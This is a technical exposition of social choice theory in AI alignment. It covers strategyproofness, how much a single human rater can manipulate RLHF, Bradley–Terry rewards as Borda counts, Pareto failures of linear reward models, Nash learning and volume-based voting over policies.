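1. If everyone prefers $x$ to $y$, then $x$ wins, because it wins in some profile and still wins after everyone moves it to the top. This gives Pareto.
2. No third alternative $z$ can win the comparison. If it did, it would still win after everyone moved $x$ to first place, which contradicts step 1.
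3. Rearranging the other alternatives moves nothing above the winner, so the result depends only on how the stakeholders order $x$ and $y$. This gives IIA.
4. If we move three alternatives to the top, one of them wins, and it still wins when we move either of the others down. It therefore beats both, so the ranking has no cycles.

Arrow's theorem implies that this group ranking has a dictator. The same stakeholder must also dictate the original rule. If $y$ won when the dictator's favourite was $x$, then $y$ would still win after we moved $x$ and $y$ to the top. The group would then rank $y$ above $x$ even though the dictator prefers $x$, which is a contradiction.

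Misreporting remains a problem when the rule outputs a full ranking instead of a single winner. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) proves that with five or more alternatives and an even number of stakeholders, no strategyproof ranking rule can both treat stakeholders alike and respect every unanimous comparison.

### What randomising buys

In a random dictatorship, the operator draws one stakeholder at random and adopts the option that stakeholder reported as their favorite. Nobody gains by lying, because a stakeholder's report matters only if the operator draws them, and they then get their favorite by reporting honestly.

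Suppose a rule picks a stakeholder at random, with probabilities fixed in advance, and chooses their favourite alternative. Gibbard proved in 1977 that, when stakeholders rank three or more alternatives, only rules of this kind are strategyproof and always choose an alternative if everyone ranks it first. Every strategyproof rule is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either uses only one stakeholder's report or chooses between two fixed alternatives. A rule limited to two alternatives fails when everyone's favourite is a third. A rule that uses one report must pick that stakeholder's favourite, since everyone else might share it.

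The drawback of a random dictatorship is that it never picks a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Suppose each of ten stakeholders has a different favourite, worth 1 to that stakeholder and 0 to the others, and all ten have the same second choice, worth 0.9 to each. A random dictatorship gives each stakeholder a one-in-ten chance of getting 1, an expected value of 0.1, so all ten would prefer the second choice. Its total value is 9, compared with an expected total of 1 under the random dictatorship.

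The theorem doesn't apply when payments are allowed, because everyone prefers to pay less, which rules out some rankings of outcomes. The operator can then charge each stakeholder for the loss their report causes the others, but this gives more weight to the values of people who can afford to pay. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such schemes for training on human feedback, and older ones that use payments to get honest opinions when nobody can check the answers.

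### How much can one rater change?

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who compare outputs in order to influence the trained system. One method they examine fits a separate reward function to each rater's comparisons and then maximises the total. Each reward is a weighted sum of features. In their example, rater 1 cares only about the first feature and rater 2 only about the second:

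| Action | Features | Value to rater 1 | Value to rater 2 | True total | Total after the false report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $a$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $b$ | 3/4, 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

If the raters report honestly, the system chooses $a$. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the system chooses $b$, and rater 1 gets 3/4 instead of 1/2. Rescaling each rater's weights to the same overall length doesn't prevent this, since $b$ still wins by about 0.53 to 0.5.

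Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that one rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. Suppose ten raters each give a weight of 0.1 to a feature that only action $a$ provides, so $a$ has a total value of about 1. Action $b$ is worth 0.01 to an eleventh rater and nothing to the others, but it has a large amount of a feature nobody cares about. If the eleventh rater claims to give that feature a weight of 1, $b$ is chosen, and the true total value falls from about 1 to 0.01. This works only because the eleventh rater can claim a weight ten times as large as anyone else's. If the other ten also had weights of 1, $b$ would lose by about 10 to 1 despite the lie.

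Preventing manipulation altogether also limits the total reward a method can guarantee. With $k$ raters, Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that a strategyproof method that doesn't randomise can't guarantee more than $1/k$ of the highest possible total. A dictatorship does worst when the dictator's favourite is worth 1 to the dictator and almost nothing to anyone else, while another option is worth nearly 1 to everybody. A random dictatorship guarantees $1/k$ if rewards are never negative, because each rater has a $1/k$ chance of getting their favourite.

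They claim the same limit for methods that randomise, but this part of the proof has a gap. It relies on Gibbard's result about lotteries, which requires honesty to be the best strategy however strongly stakeholders prefer one alternative to another. The proof shows this for only one pattern of preference strengths.

### Medians

When preferences are single-peaked, the median is strategyproof. In the earlier example, three stakeholders wanted a robot's top speed to be 2, 3 and 6 km/h. If the operator uses the median, 3, the stakeholder who wants 6 gains nothing by asking for 20. If the operator uses the average instead, that stakeholder can ask for 13 and get 6.

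Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this idea to reward functions. Their method estimates each rater's weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses a policy that does well by those medians even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. They assume that the system can adjust each feature independently, so the best policy raises a feature as far as possible if its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible if the median is negative. This amounts to a majority vote on each feature, so exaggeration doesn't help. A rater may still gain slightly by lying because the method estimates the weights from noisy comparisons, but the possible gain shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater.

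They also claim that the policy approaches the highest total as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow, but this isn't true in general. Suppose 60% of raters give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 3. The average weight is 0.6, so raising the feature increases the total. But the median is −1, so the method lowers the feature however many raters there are. The proof treats the median of a large group as close to the average, but the two can be far apart when opinions are skewed.

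### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a system that repeatedly chooses between two answers. Each person values an answer by a weighted sum of its features. For question $z$, let $\alpha_z$ be the difference between the two answers' features, and let $p_z$ be the probability that the system gives the first answer. The system's impact is

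$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\left(p_z - \tfrac12\right)\alpha_z\right]$$

where the average is over the questions the system will face. If $\theta_i$ is the list of person $i$'s weights, the dot product $\theta_i \cdot \psi$ is that person's welfare gain compared with random answers.

Impact in this system is analogous to a policy's occupancy measure, in that everyone's welfare is linear in impact and the possible impacts form a polytope. A model's parameters affect welfare in a more complicated way, so it is easier to choose an impact first and then find parameters that produce it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model with one parameter per feature can produce any impact inside the polytope and get arbitrarily close to any impact on its boundary.

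Another class of rules holds a separate vote on each question. Extra votes for an answer must never make it less likely, and the system must give any answer that everyone votes for. All such rules are strategyproof, because a false vote can only make the voter's less preferred answer to that question more likely, and it doesn't affect any other question. Votes also don't record how strongly a stakeholder prefers an answer, so nobody can gain by exaggerating.

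The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply because stakeholders can't rank complete sets of answers in every possible order. Someone who prefers "yes" to "no" on one question prefers it whatever the other answers are. Arrow's theorem still applies, since two independent yes-or-no choices produce free triples, which are sets of three outcomes that stakeholders can rank in any order. The restriction to linear preferences therefore allows honest reporting but not a consistent group ranking.

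Voting on each question separately can leave everyone worse off than a different set of answers would. Suppose there are three people and three questions, and each person gains 10 from "yes" on a different question but loses 1 from "yes" on each of the other two. The majority votes "no" every time, so everybody gets 0. If all three answers were "yes", each person would get 8.

A random dictatorship is a rule of this kind, in which the probability of each answer equals its share of the vote. The operator could build a separate model for each person and draw one at random, but Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model is enough. Just as one policy can match the returns of a coin toss between two others, one set of parameters can reproduce the average impact of everyone's favourite models, or approximate it if that average lies on the boundary of the polytope. The single model has the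 same average effect on each person's welfare as the lottery, but it may answer a particular question differently.

### Four sets of real choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's weights from choices about who should receive a kidney, where a charity should send food, which language-model response is better, and whom a vehicle should spare in a trolley problem. They then compared a random dictatorship, in which everyone has an equal chance, with the system that maximises total welfare:

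| Choices | Share of welfare gain lost | Average majority margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language-model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The margin is the difference between the shares of people who favour each answer, so 0.66 means a split of 83% to 17%. The loss is smaller where people agree more. In theory, the loss can approach 100% if a few people have strong preferences and nearly everyone else has weak preferences the opposite way. In the language-model data, some of the 2,387 annotators would do better with random answers than with either system.

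These percentages depend on comparing strength of preference across people. The method infers larger weights for people who choose more consistently, so their preferences count for more in the total, although people can choose consistently even when they hardly care about the outcome. The trolley figure is especially uncertain, because the estimated weights predicted only about 60% of the choices held back for testing.

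### When developers pool everyone's answers

Developers commonly pool all raters' comparisons and fit one reward function to them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, if the training questions match those the system will face, the fitted model has the same effect as picking a random rater for each question and copying that rater's answer. A rater who supplies one in a thousand answers to a question can therefore change the answer frequencies by at most 0.1 percentage points.

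Within that limit, raters can gain by exaggerating. A rater with a slight preference might choose the preferred answer 60% of the time when answering honestly, but would have more influence by choosing it every time. If raters already choose their preferred answer every time when answering honestly, they can't gain by exaggerating, and honesty is their best strategy.

The limit on each rater's influence assumes that the system varies its answers as the fitted model does. If developers train it to always give the highest-scoring answer, a tiny change in the scores can decide a close question. With three or more possible answers, raters may also gain by ranking a strong rival last, as the supporters of $A$ did. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with showing that training on pooled comparisons can amount to a Borda count, which gives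 raters a reason to misreport.

Unreliable answers may be a bigger problem in practice than strategic ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many raters' answers don't reflect genuine preferences, because people often make up an opinion on the spot or interpret the same question differently. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority's judgement about whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This figure comes from removing a whole group, so it doesn't show how much one person could change the result. A strategyproof rule wouldn't make these annotators' answers reliable, since they may have no settled preference to report.

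## Which of Arrow's conditions does training on human feedback give up?

Raters can disagree even if they all answer honestly and have settled preferences, but developers who train a language model on their answers still need one reward function. The usual method fits a single reward function to all the raters' comparisons. This method gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and a common simplified form of it can also violate the Pareto condition.

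### From comparisons to a reward

Developers show a stakeholder a prompt and two responses, and ask which response is better. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, assumes that each response $y$ has a hidden reward $r(y)$, and that a randomly chosen stakeholder prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 1/2. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Developers look for the rewards that make the observed answers most likely, which means minimising

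$$\sum \log\left(1+e^{-(r(y^+)-r(y^-))}\right)$$

where the sum runs over all comparisons, $y^+$ is the response the stakeholder chose and $y^-$ is the one they rejected. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The Bradley–Terry model makes sense if everybody is trying to judge the same thing and sometimes gets it wrong. But a 60–40 split may mean that 60% of people firmly prefer one response and 40% the other. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the method treats real disagreement as noise around a common truth. When the disagreement is real, fitting the reward is an aggregation rule, since it turns conflicting preferences into one ranking of the responses.

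### Why the ranking is a Borda count

In the earlier Borda example, three stakeholders rank $A, B, C$ and two rank $B, C, A$. If these are now three responses to one prompt, each response wins this share of its comparisons:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The totals are the Borda scores of 6, 7 and 2 divided by the number of stakeholders. If developers sample every pair equally often, collect plenty of answers, and can give each response any reward, the fitted rewards rank the responses in the same order as these totals.

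The slope of the loss with respect to $r(B)$ is the total win rate that the model predicts for $B$ minus $B$'s actual total. At the minimum the slope is zero, so the predicted total equals the actual one, and the same holds for $A$ and $C$. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted chance of beating each opponent, so it also has a higher total. Ranking by reward therefore gives the same order as ranking by total win rate.

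In this example the fitted rewards are about 1.55 for $B$, 1.24 for $A$ and 0 for $C$. The model predicts that 58% of stakeholders prefer $B$ to $A$, but only 40% do. No choice of rewards would reproduce all three win rates.

The later training step can magnify a small lead like this one. With the usual kind of penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{\beta r(y)}$, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. At $\beta = 10$, the lead of 0.31 multiplies the probability of $B$ relative to $A$ by about 21.

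Whether $B$ should win is debatable. Three of the five stakeholders prefer $A$, but the other two rank it last. Nobody ranks $B$ last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses over ones with strong but narrower support. Critics usually complain that it favours bland answers.

### The influence of the sampling

The Borda count satisfies Pareto, but it violates IIA and gives raters a reason to misreport. The fitted reward has the same properties, and its ranking also depends on which pairs developers sample. Suppose they draw both responses in each pair at random from the same pool, and $C$ makes up a share $c$ of the pool. The reward then ranks each response by its average win rate against the pool. If we count a response's comparison with itself as a tie, $A$'s win rate is 0.1 higher than $B$'s against both $A$ and $B$, while $B$'s is 0.4 higher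 than $A$'s against $C$. So $B$ comes first only if $0.4c > 0.1(1-c)$, that is, if $C$ makes up more than a fifth of the pool.

The pool usually comes from a language model, which may produce many paraphrases of one answer and few of another. $A$ wins if one response in ten is a version of $C$, but $B$ wins if three in ten are, even though the stakeholders' preferences are the same. According to Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) showed that reweighting the loss can make the rewards robust to near-copies.

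Developers sometimes replace the individual answers on each pair with the majority's answer before fitting the reward. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. $A$ now wins both its contests and comes first. In the scheduler's cycle, every policy wins one contest, so all three tie. Copeland's rule satisfies Pareto too, because if everyone prefers $x$ to $y$, then $x$ beats $y$ and every response that $y$ beats. But it also violates IIA, because the number of contests that $x$ and $y$ win depends on how they do against other responses.

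### When the reward reverses a unanimous preference

A reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so developers can't fit a separate reward for every possible response. Instead, the model computes the reward from features of the response. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of the features, and training sets only the weights.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that this restriction can make training violate Pareto as well as IIA. The result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and nearly any other convex loss developers might use. It holds even if every stakeholder ranks every response without error and bases that ranking on a weighted sum of the same features.

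This version of their counterexample uses numbers chosen to suit the Bradley–Terry loss. Responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Two thirds of stakeholders give both features a weight of 1, so their ranking is $a, b, c$. The other third want as little of the first feature as possible and don't care about the second, so their ranking is $c, b, a$.

Because the two rankings are exact opposites, the best fit puts $b$ halfway between the other two, with rewards of about 0.94, 0.47 and 0. $a$ and $b$ have the same amount of the second feature, while $c$ has none. A weighted sum can therefore put $b$ halfway only if the second feature has a weight of zero, and the fitted weights are about 0.47 and 0.

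We now add a near-copy of each response. The copies of $a$ and $b$ have 0.01 less of the first feature, and $c'$, the copy of $c$, has features (−0.01, 0.02). Everyone prefers $c'$ to $c$, because the majority gain 0.02 from the second feature and lose only 0.01 from the first, while the minority prefer less of the first. Refitting changes the weights only slightly, to about 0.46 and 0.02. The reward for $c'$ is about −0.004 and the reward for $c$ is still 0, so the collective ranking puts $c$ above $c'$.

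The features allow the right ranking, since the majority's own weights would rank $c'$ above $c$. The fitted weights get it wrong because the loss hardly depends on this comparison. The loss is about 0.695 per answer when the two responses are ranked wrongly, and would be 0.693 if they had equal rewards. The disputed comparisons between $a$, $b$ and $c$ involve much larger differences in reward, so they determine the weights. If the minority adopted the majority's ranking, some weights would fit every comparison and $c'$ would rank above $c$. The order of $c$ and $c'$ would then change even though nobody's preference between them had, which violates IIA.

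In the example, the rule also violates pairwise majority consistency. This condition requires the rule to return any ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair and that some set of weights can produce. The ranking held by the two thirds meets both requirements, but the rule does not return it.

Replacing the answers with majority labels doesn't help. Ge and colleagues prove that if the collective ranking must come from a weighted sum, no rule that uses only the majority's preference on each pair satisfies Pareto. They propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. At each place, it picks the response with the highest Copeland score among those that still allow some set of weights to produce the ranking so far and respect every unanimous preference. This rule satisfies Pareto and pairwise majority consistency, and developers can choose weights that produce its ranking.

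### Richer rewards or better data

A more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy show that the Pareto condition can fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded weights. In both cases, it can fail with only three stakeholders and two features.

However, Hollender and Kraiczy's counterexample grows with the model. For polynomials of degree $d$, it uses $d(d+1)+2$ responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. On a fixed set of responses, a flexible enough model can set each response's reward separately, and Pareto then holds again because the ranking is a Borda count. So the theorem shows that no fixed polynomial degree guarantees Pareto for every set of responses. It doesn't show how often a large reward model would reverse a unanimous preference.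 Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that deeper networks have the same weakness.

Their other approach is to change the data. When rewards are weighted sums of features, a comparison matters only through the difference between the two responses' features, which has a direction and a length. If these differences cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, and at least two stakeholders want different things, the fitted weights respect every unanimous preference, including preferences between responses that nobody has compared.

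With such even data, a stakeholder's loss depends only on the size of the fitted weights and on how closely their direction matches that of the stakeholder's weights. If the fitted weights gave a negative score to a change everyone wants, we could tilt them towards that change without altering their size. This would bring them closer to every stakeholder's weights and lower the total loss, so the original weights could not have been the best fit.

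Developers can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Achieving even coverage is much harder when responses have hundreds of features, and Hollender and Kraiczy show that it isn't enough if lengths vary. Pairwise majority consistency still fails under ideal data, although they doubt that it is desirable here. With two groups of stakeholders, it would require the weights to jump from one group's to the other's when a 49% minority became a 51% majority.

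### How often it happens in data

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measured the failures and proposed a remedy. (They also note that the proof by Ge and colleagues contains an incorrect value for the weights, which can be corrected.) Their method adds a separate correction, called slack, to each response's reward:

$$r(y) = \theta \cdot x_y + \varepsilon_y$$

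Here $x_y$ is the list of features, $\theta$ the list of weights and $\varepsilon_y$ the slack. The method minimizes the total slack while requiring the rewards to agree with every unanimous preference and every majority preference by at least a fixed margin. If the majority preferences form cycles, the method drops enough of them to break the cycles but keeps all the unanimous ones. A solution always exists, whereas the rule proposed by Ge and colleagues may return nothing if some stakeholders' rankings don't come from a weighted sum.

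But slack is only available for responses in the data, so developers would have to score new responses with the weights alone. A second version of the method therefore adds a penalty when the weights by themselves get a comparison wrong. Nasipuri and colleagues tested both on a dataset in which groups of five people each ranked four statements that a language model had written about a topic under discussion. They sampled 500 of these groups, described each statement by 768 features, and counted how many preferences the weights reversed without the slack:

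| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest slack | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack with a penalty for errors | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The first column is more worrying than the second for the Bradley–Terry fit, which reversed about one in 45 unanimous preferences. The second is harder to interpret, since a Borda count is supposed to overrule some majorities. Nasipuri and colleagues also counted errors on the same preferences that their methods were built to satisfy. With 768 weights for 2,000 statements, a good score on those preferences is weak evidence of how the weights would rank new statements.

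### Cycles that no reward can match

A Bradley–Terry reward can disagree with the majority even when the majority's preferences are consistent, as they are in the five-stakeholder example. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, a reward that agrees with the majority on every pair exists exactly when there is no majority cycle.

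We only need to look for cycles of three. Suppose $y_1$ beats $y_2$, $y_2$ beats $y_3$, and the cycle continues through more responses back to $y_1$. If $y_3$ beats $y_1$, the first three form a cycle. If $y_1$ beats $y_3$, we can leave out $y_2$ and get a shorter cycle. Repeating this always ends with a cycle of three.

Liu and colleagues then calculate how likely cycles are if stakeholders draw their rankings at random. In the simplest model, called impartial culture, every ranking is equally likely. Three stakeholders can rank three responses in $6^3 = 216$ ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, so the chance is 1 in 18. With more responses, we can divide them into separate groups of three, each of which has an independent 1-in-18 chance of containing a cycle. The chance of at least one cycle among $n$ responses is therefore at least

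$$1 - \left(\tfrac{17}{18}\right)^{\lfloor n/3 \rfloor}$$

The chance is about 44% for 30 responses and 99.7% for 300. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of stakeholders of three or more, it approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

They extend this to the Luce model, in which each response has a weight and more popular responses have higher weights. A stakeholder draws a first choice with probability proportional to weight, then draws a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the response with weight 3 has a one-half chance of being ranked first. As long as the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, the chance of a cycle still approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

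From this they conclude that reward models will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences, which seems too strong. In the Luce model, a random stakeholder prefers a response of weight $\lambda$ to one of weight $\lambda'$ with probability $\lambda/(\lambda+\lambda')$. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $r = \log\lambda$, so one reward function describes the whole population exactly. The cycles arise because a small group is an imperfect sample of that population. If the weights differ and the number of responses is fixed, the cycles disappear as more people take part. They matter if the small group contains everyone whose preferences count, but less if it stands in for millions of users.

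A single cycle may also be unimportant. Among 300 responses there are about 4.5 million groups of three, and a cycle in any one of them rules out a perfect reward, even if the three responses are nearly equal in quality. Liu and colleagues cite evidence of cyclic preferences in other real data, but they don't measure how often cycles occur in the comparisons that developers collect.

### What the reward model can distinguish

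A cycle can also go undetected when the reward model's features don't distinguish between responses. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, by Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), splits the loss from using a reward into two parts. The first comes from features that don't distinguish responses people care about. The second comes from preferences that no reward can reproduce even when the features do distinguish them. The same split applies to direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

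In their example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 2/3. If the reward model has only one yes-or-no feature as input, and the first and third responses share it, the model must give those two the same reward. A second feature can let it give all three different rewards, but it still can't reproduce the probabilities. That would require the differences in reward around the cycle to add up to $3\log 2$, or about 2.08, and they always add up to 0.

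In both cases the best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 1/2 for every pair. The loss is also the same, about 0.057 per pair above the minimum. The second feature reveals the disagreement but doesn't resolve it, so it only moves this loss from the first part to the second part.

Dong and colleagues tested this on simulated preferences and on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As they used more features, the first part of the loss fell and the second rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. They conclude that richer features can make a reward model worse. But extra features can't make the best possible fit worse, because a model can leave them unused. The rise in the total presumably comes from imperfect fitting or some other detail of the experiments.

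Their results don't show how common cycles are either. The five-stakeholder example has no cycle, but it would also add to the second part of the loss, because no reward reproduces its win rates.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

If a single ranking can't represent the group's preferences, developers can train the system without one. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed such a method, Nash learning from human feedback, in 2024. It estimates $P(y \succ y')$ separately for each pair, without assuming that the probabilities come from rewards. It then looks for a policy $\pi$ that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

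$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a random stakeholder prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. In practice developers add penalties for moving too far from the original model. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that without these penalties, the solution matches maximal lotteries, a voting rule that Peter Fishburn studied in 1984. A maximal lottery is a random choice that no alternative beats more than half the time.

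In the scheduler's cycle, $x$ beats $y$, $y$ beats $z$ and $z$ beats $x$, each with probability 2/3. The maximal lottery chooses each policy with probability 1/3. Against $x$, it ties when it also chooses $x$, wins with probability 1/3 when it chooses $y$, and wins with probability 2/3 when it chooses $z$. Its overall chance is

$$\tfrac13\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac23\right) = \tfrac12$$

By symmetry, the same is true against $y$ and $z$. Any other lottery would lose more than half the time to one of the three.

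If the margins differ, each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose $x$ beats $y$ by 60 to 40, $y$ beats $z$ by 60 to 40, and $z$ beats $x$ by 70 to 30. The margins are 20, 20 and 40 points, so the lottery chooses $x$ with probability 1/4, $y$ with probability 1/2 and $z$ with probability 1/4. The lottery wins against $x$ with probability $\tfrac14 \times 0.5 + \tfrac12 \times 0.4 + \tfrac14 \times 0.7 = 0.5$, and likewise against $y$ and $z$.

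The pairwise probabilities satisfy IIA, because each depends only on how stakeholders compare those two responses. The lottery also satisfies Pareto. If everyone prefers $x$ to $y$, then $x$ beats $y$ and does at least as well as $y$ against every other response. If the lottery ever chose $y$, $x$ would beat the lottery more than half the time. The method gives up a transitive collective ranking. That may be acceptable for a system that only has to give answers, but a user who asks the same question twice may get different answers, and the method provides no scores for comparing responses.

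Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the solution to Nash learning is a single response exactly when a majority prefers that response to each of the others. Otherwise, the solution mixes at least three responses. Under the Luce model, such a majority winner becomes rare as the number of responses $n$ grows. With three stakeholders, the probability that one exists shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences, while training on a reward tends to settle on one response if the penalty is weak.

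However, the lottery doesn't give minorities a share of the answers in proportion to their size. Nash learning mixes responses because the majority's preferences are inconsistent, not to protect the people the majority outvotes. In the five-stakeholder example, $A$ beats both other responses by 3 to 2, so Nash learning always selects $A$, which two stakeholders rank last. The Bradley–Terry reward is highest for $B$, which nobody ranks last. With only two responses, a 51% majority decides every answer.

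The table assumes enough data to estimate every preference accurately, and it leaves out the penalties for moving away from the original model.

| Method | What it returns | Condition it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry with a separate reward for each response | Borda ranking | IIA |
| The same, fitted to majority labels | Copeland ranking | IIA |
| Bradley–Terry with a weighted sum of features | Ranking by the fitted weights | IIA and Pareto |
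| The same, with comparisons of equal length in all directions | Ranking by the fitted weights | IIA |
| Copeland order limited to what weights can produce | Ranking by a weighted sum | IIA, and unrestricted domain because stakeholders' rankings must also come from weighted sums |
| Weights with the smallest slack | Ranking of the responses in the data | IIA, and Pareto if developers drop the slack |
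| Nash learning | Lottery over responses | Transitive collective ranking |

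## How can a joint policy be chosen all the same?

No aggregation rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, but a system still has to run some policy. An operator who knows the stakeholders' reward functions can hold a vote over policies, or maximise a welfare function of the returns. If each stakeholder has its own agent, the agents can also negotiate.

### Voting by volume

Nobody could rank every policy one by one, so Alamdari and colleagues measure policies instead of counting them. Each policy is a point in the occupancy polytope, and its rank for stakeholder $i$ is the share of the polytope's volume that the stakeholder likes no better:

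$$F_i(\pi) = \frac{\text{volume of the policies } \pi' \text{ with } J_i(\pi') \le J_i(\pi)}{\text{volume of all policies}}$$

A policy with a rank of 0.9 for a stakeholder is at least as good for them as 90% of policies drawn at random from the polytope. Doubling a stakeholder's rewards or adding a constant to them changes none of the ranks, so the operator doesn't need a common unit.

Several voting rules carry over once policies have ranks:

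- The Borda count picks the policy with the highest total rank.
- In approval voting, a stakeholder approves every policy with a rank of at least $\alpha$, and the policy with the most approvals wins. At $\alpha = 1$ stakeholders approve only their favourites, which is plurality voting.
- Quantile fairness looks at the stakeholder with the lowest rank and makes that rank as high as possible.
- The proportional veto core gives any group of $k$ out of $n$ stakeholders a veto over a share $k/n$ of the policies. The group blocks a policy if all its members prefer the same set of other policies to it, and that set takes up more than the remaining share of the volume.

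### Three laboratories and a triangle

In the scheduler example, a policy gives probabilities $p_x$, $p_y$ and $p_z$ to the three queue orders, so the polytope is a triangle. Laboratory 1 has a return of $2p_x + p_y$, so the policies that give it a return of $v$ lie on a straight line across the triangle.

If $v$ is at most 1, this line cuts off a small triangle at corner $z$, the laboratory's worst policy. The line crosses one edge at a fraction $v/2$ of its length and the other at a fraction $v$, so the small triangle has $v^2/2$ of the total area. If $v$ is above 1, the line cuts off a triangle at corner $x$ with $(2-v)^2/2$ of the area. The rank is therefore

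$$F(v) = \begin{cases} v^2/2 & \text{if } v \le 1 \\ 1-(2-v)^2/2 & \text{if } v \ge 1 \end{cases}$$

and the same formula works for the other two laboratories.

| Policy | Returns to 1, 2, 3 | Ranks | Total rank | Lowest rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always $x$ | 2, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Each order with probability 1/3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| $y$ with probability 1/4, $z$ with 3/4 | 0.25, 1.25, 1.5 | 0.03, 0.72, 0.88 | 1.625 | 0.03 |

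The equal mixture is the best policy by quantile fairness. The three returns always add up to 3, so somebody's return is at most 1 and somebody's rank is at most 0.5.

Under the Borda count, the policy in the last row ties for first with the two others we get by rotating the laboratories' roles. Each of these policies satisfies two laboratories and does very little for the third, even though the situation is symmetrical. Because most policies have middling returns, raising a laboratory's return from the middle moves a policy past many others in that laboratory's ranking, while lowering a return that is already near the bottom moves it behind only a few.

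The result of approval voting depends on the threshold $\alpha$. All three laboratories can approve the same policy if $\alpha$ is at most 1/2. Two can do so up to $\alpha = 7/9$, with a policy that chooses $y$ with probability 1/3 and $z$ with probability 2/3. Above 7/9, no policy gets more than one approval.

The veto core excludes the Borda winner because Laboratory 1 can veto a third of the policies on its own and prefers 97% of all policies to the Borda winner. The equal mixture is in the core. The policies that any two laboratories both prefer to it make up only a sixth of the triangle, and the two would need more than a third to block it.

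### What the volume rules guarantee and what they cost

The veto core is never empty if we require the preferred set to exceed the remaining share by a small margin. Alamdari and colleagues take the proof from work by Chaudhury and colleagues on federated learning. In the proof, each stakeholder in turn removes the remaining policies they like least, up to slightly less than $1/n$ of the original volume. Some policies always remain, and all of them are in the core.

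Under quantile fairness, the centre of mass of the polytope has a rank of at least $1/e$, or about 0.37, for every possible reward function, regardless of the number of stakeholders. This follows from Grünbaum's theorem that any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex shape leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side. For a triangle, each side keeps at least 4/9 of the area.

No higher guarantee is possible in general. Alamdari and colleagues give an example in which each stakeholder wants a different action, but it doesn't show this, because with three actions the equal mixture has a rank of 5/9. The example works if each stakeholder instead wants to avoid a different action, which lowers the rank to 4/9. The guarantee is also modest, since the operator can find the centre of mass without asking anyone what they want. A computer can usually do better by trying different values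 of $q$ and checking, with a linear programme, whether some policy gives everybody a rank of at least $q$.

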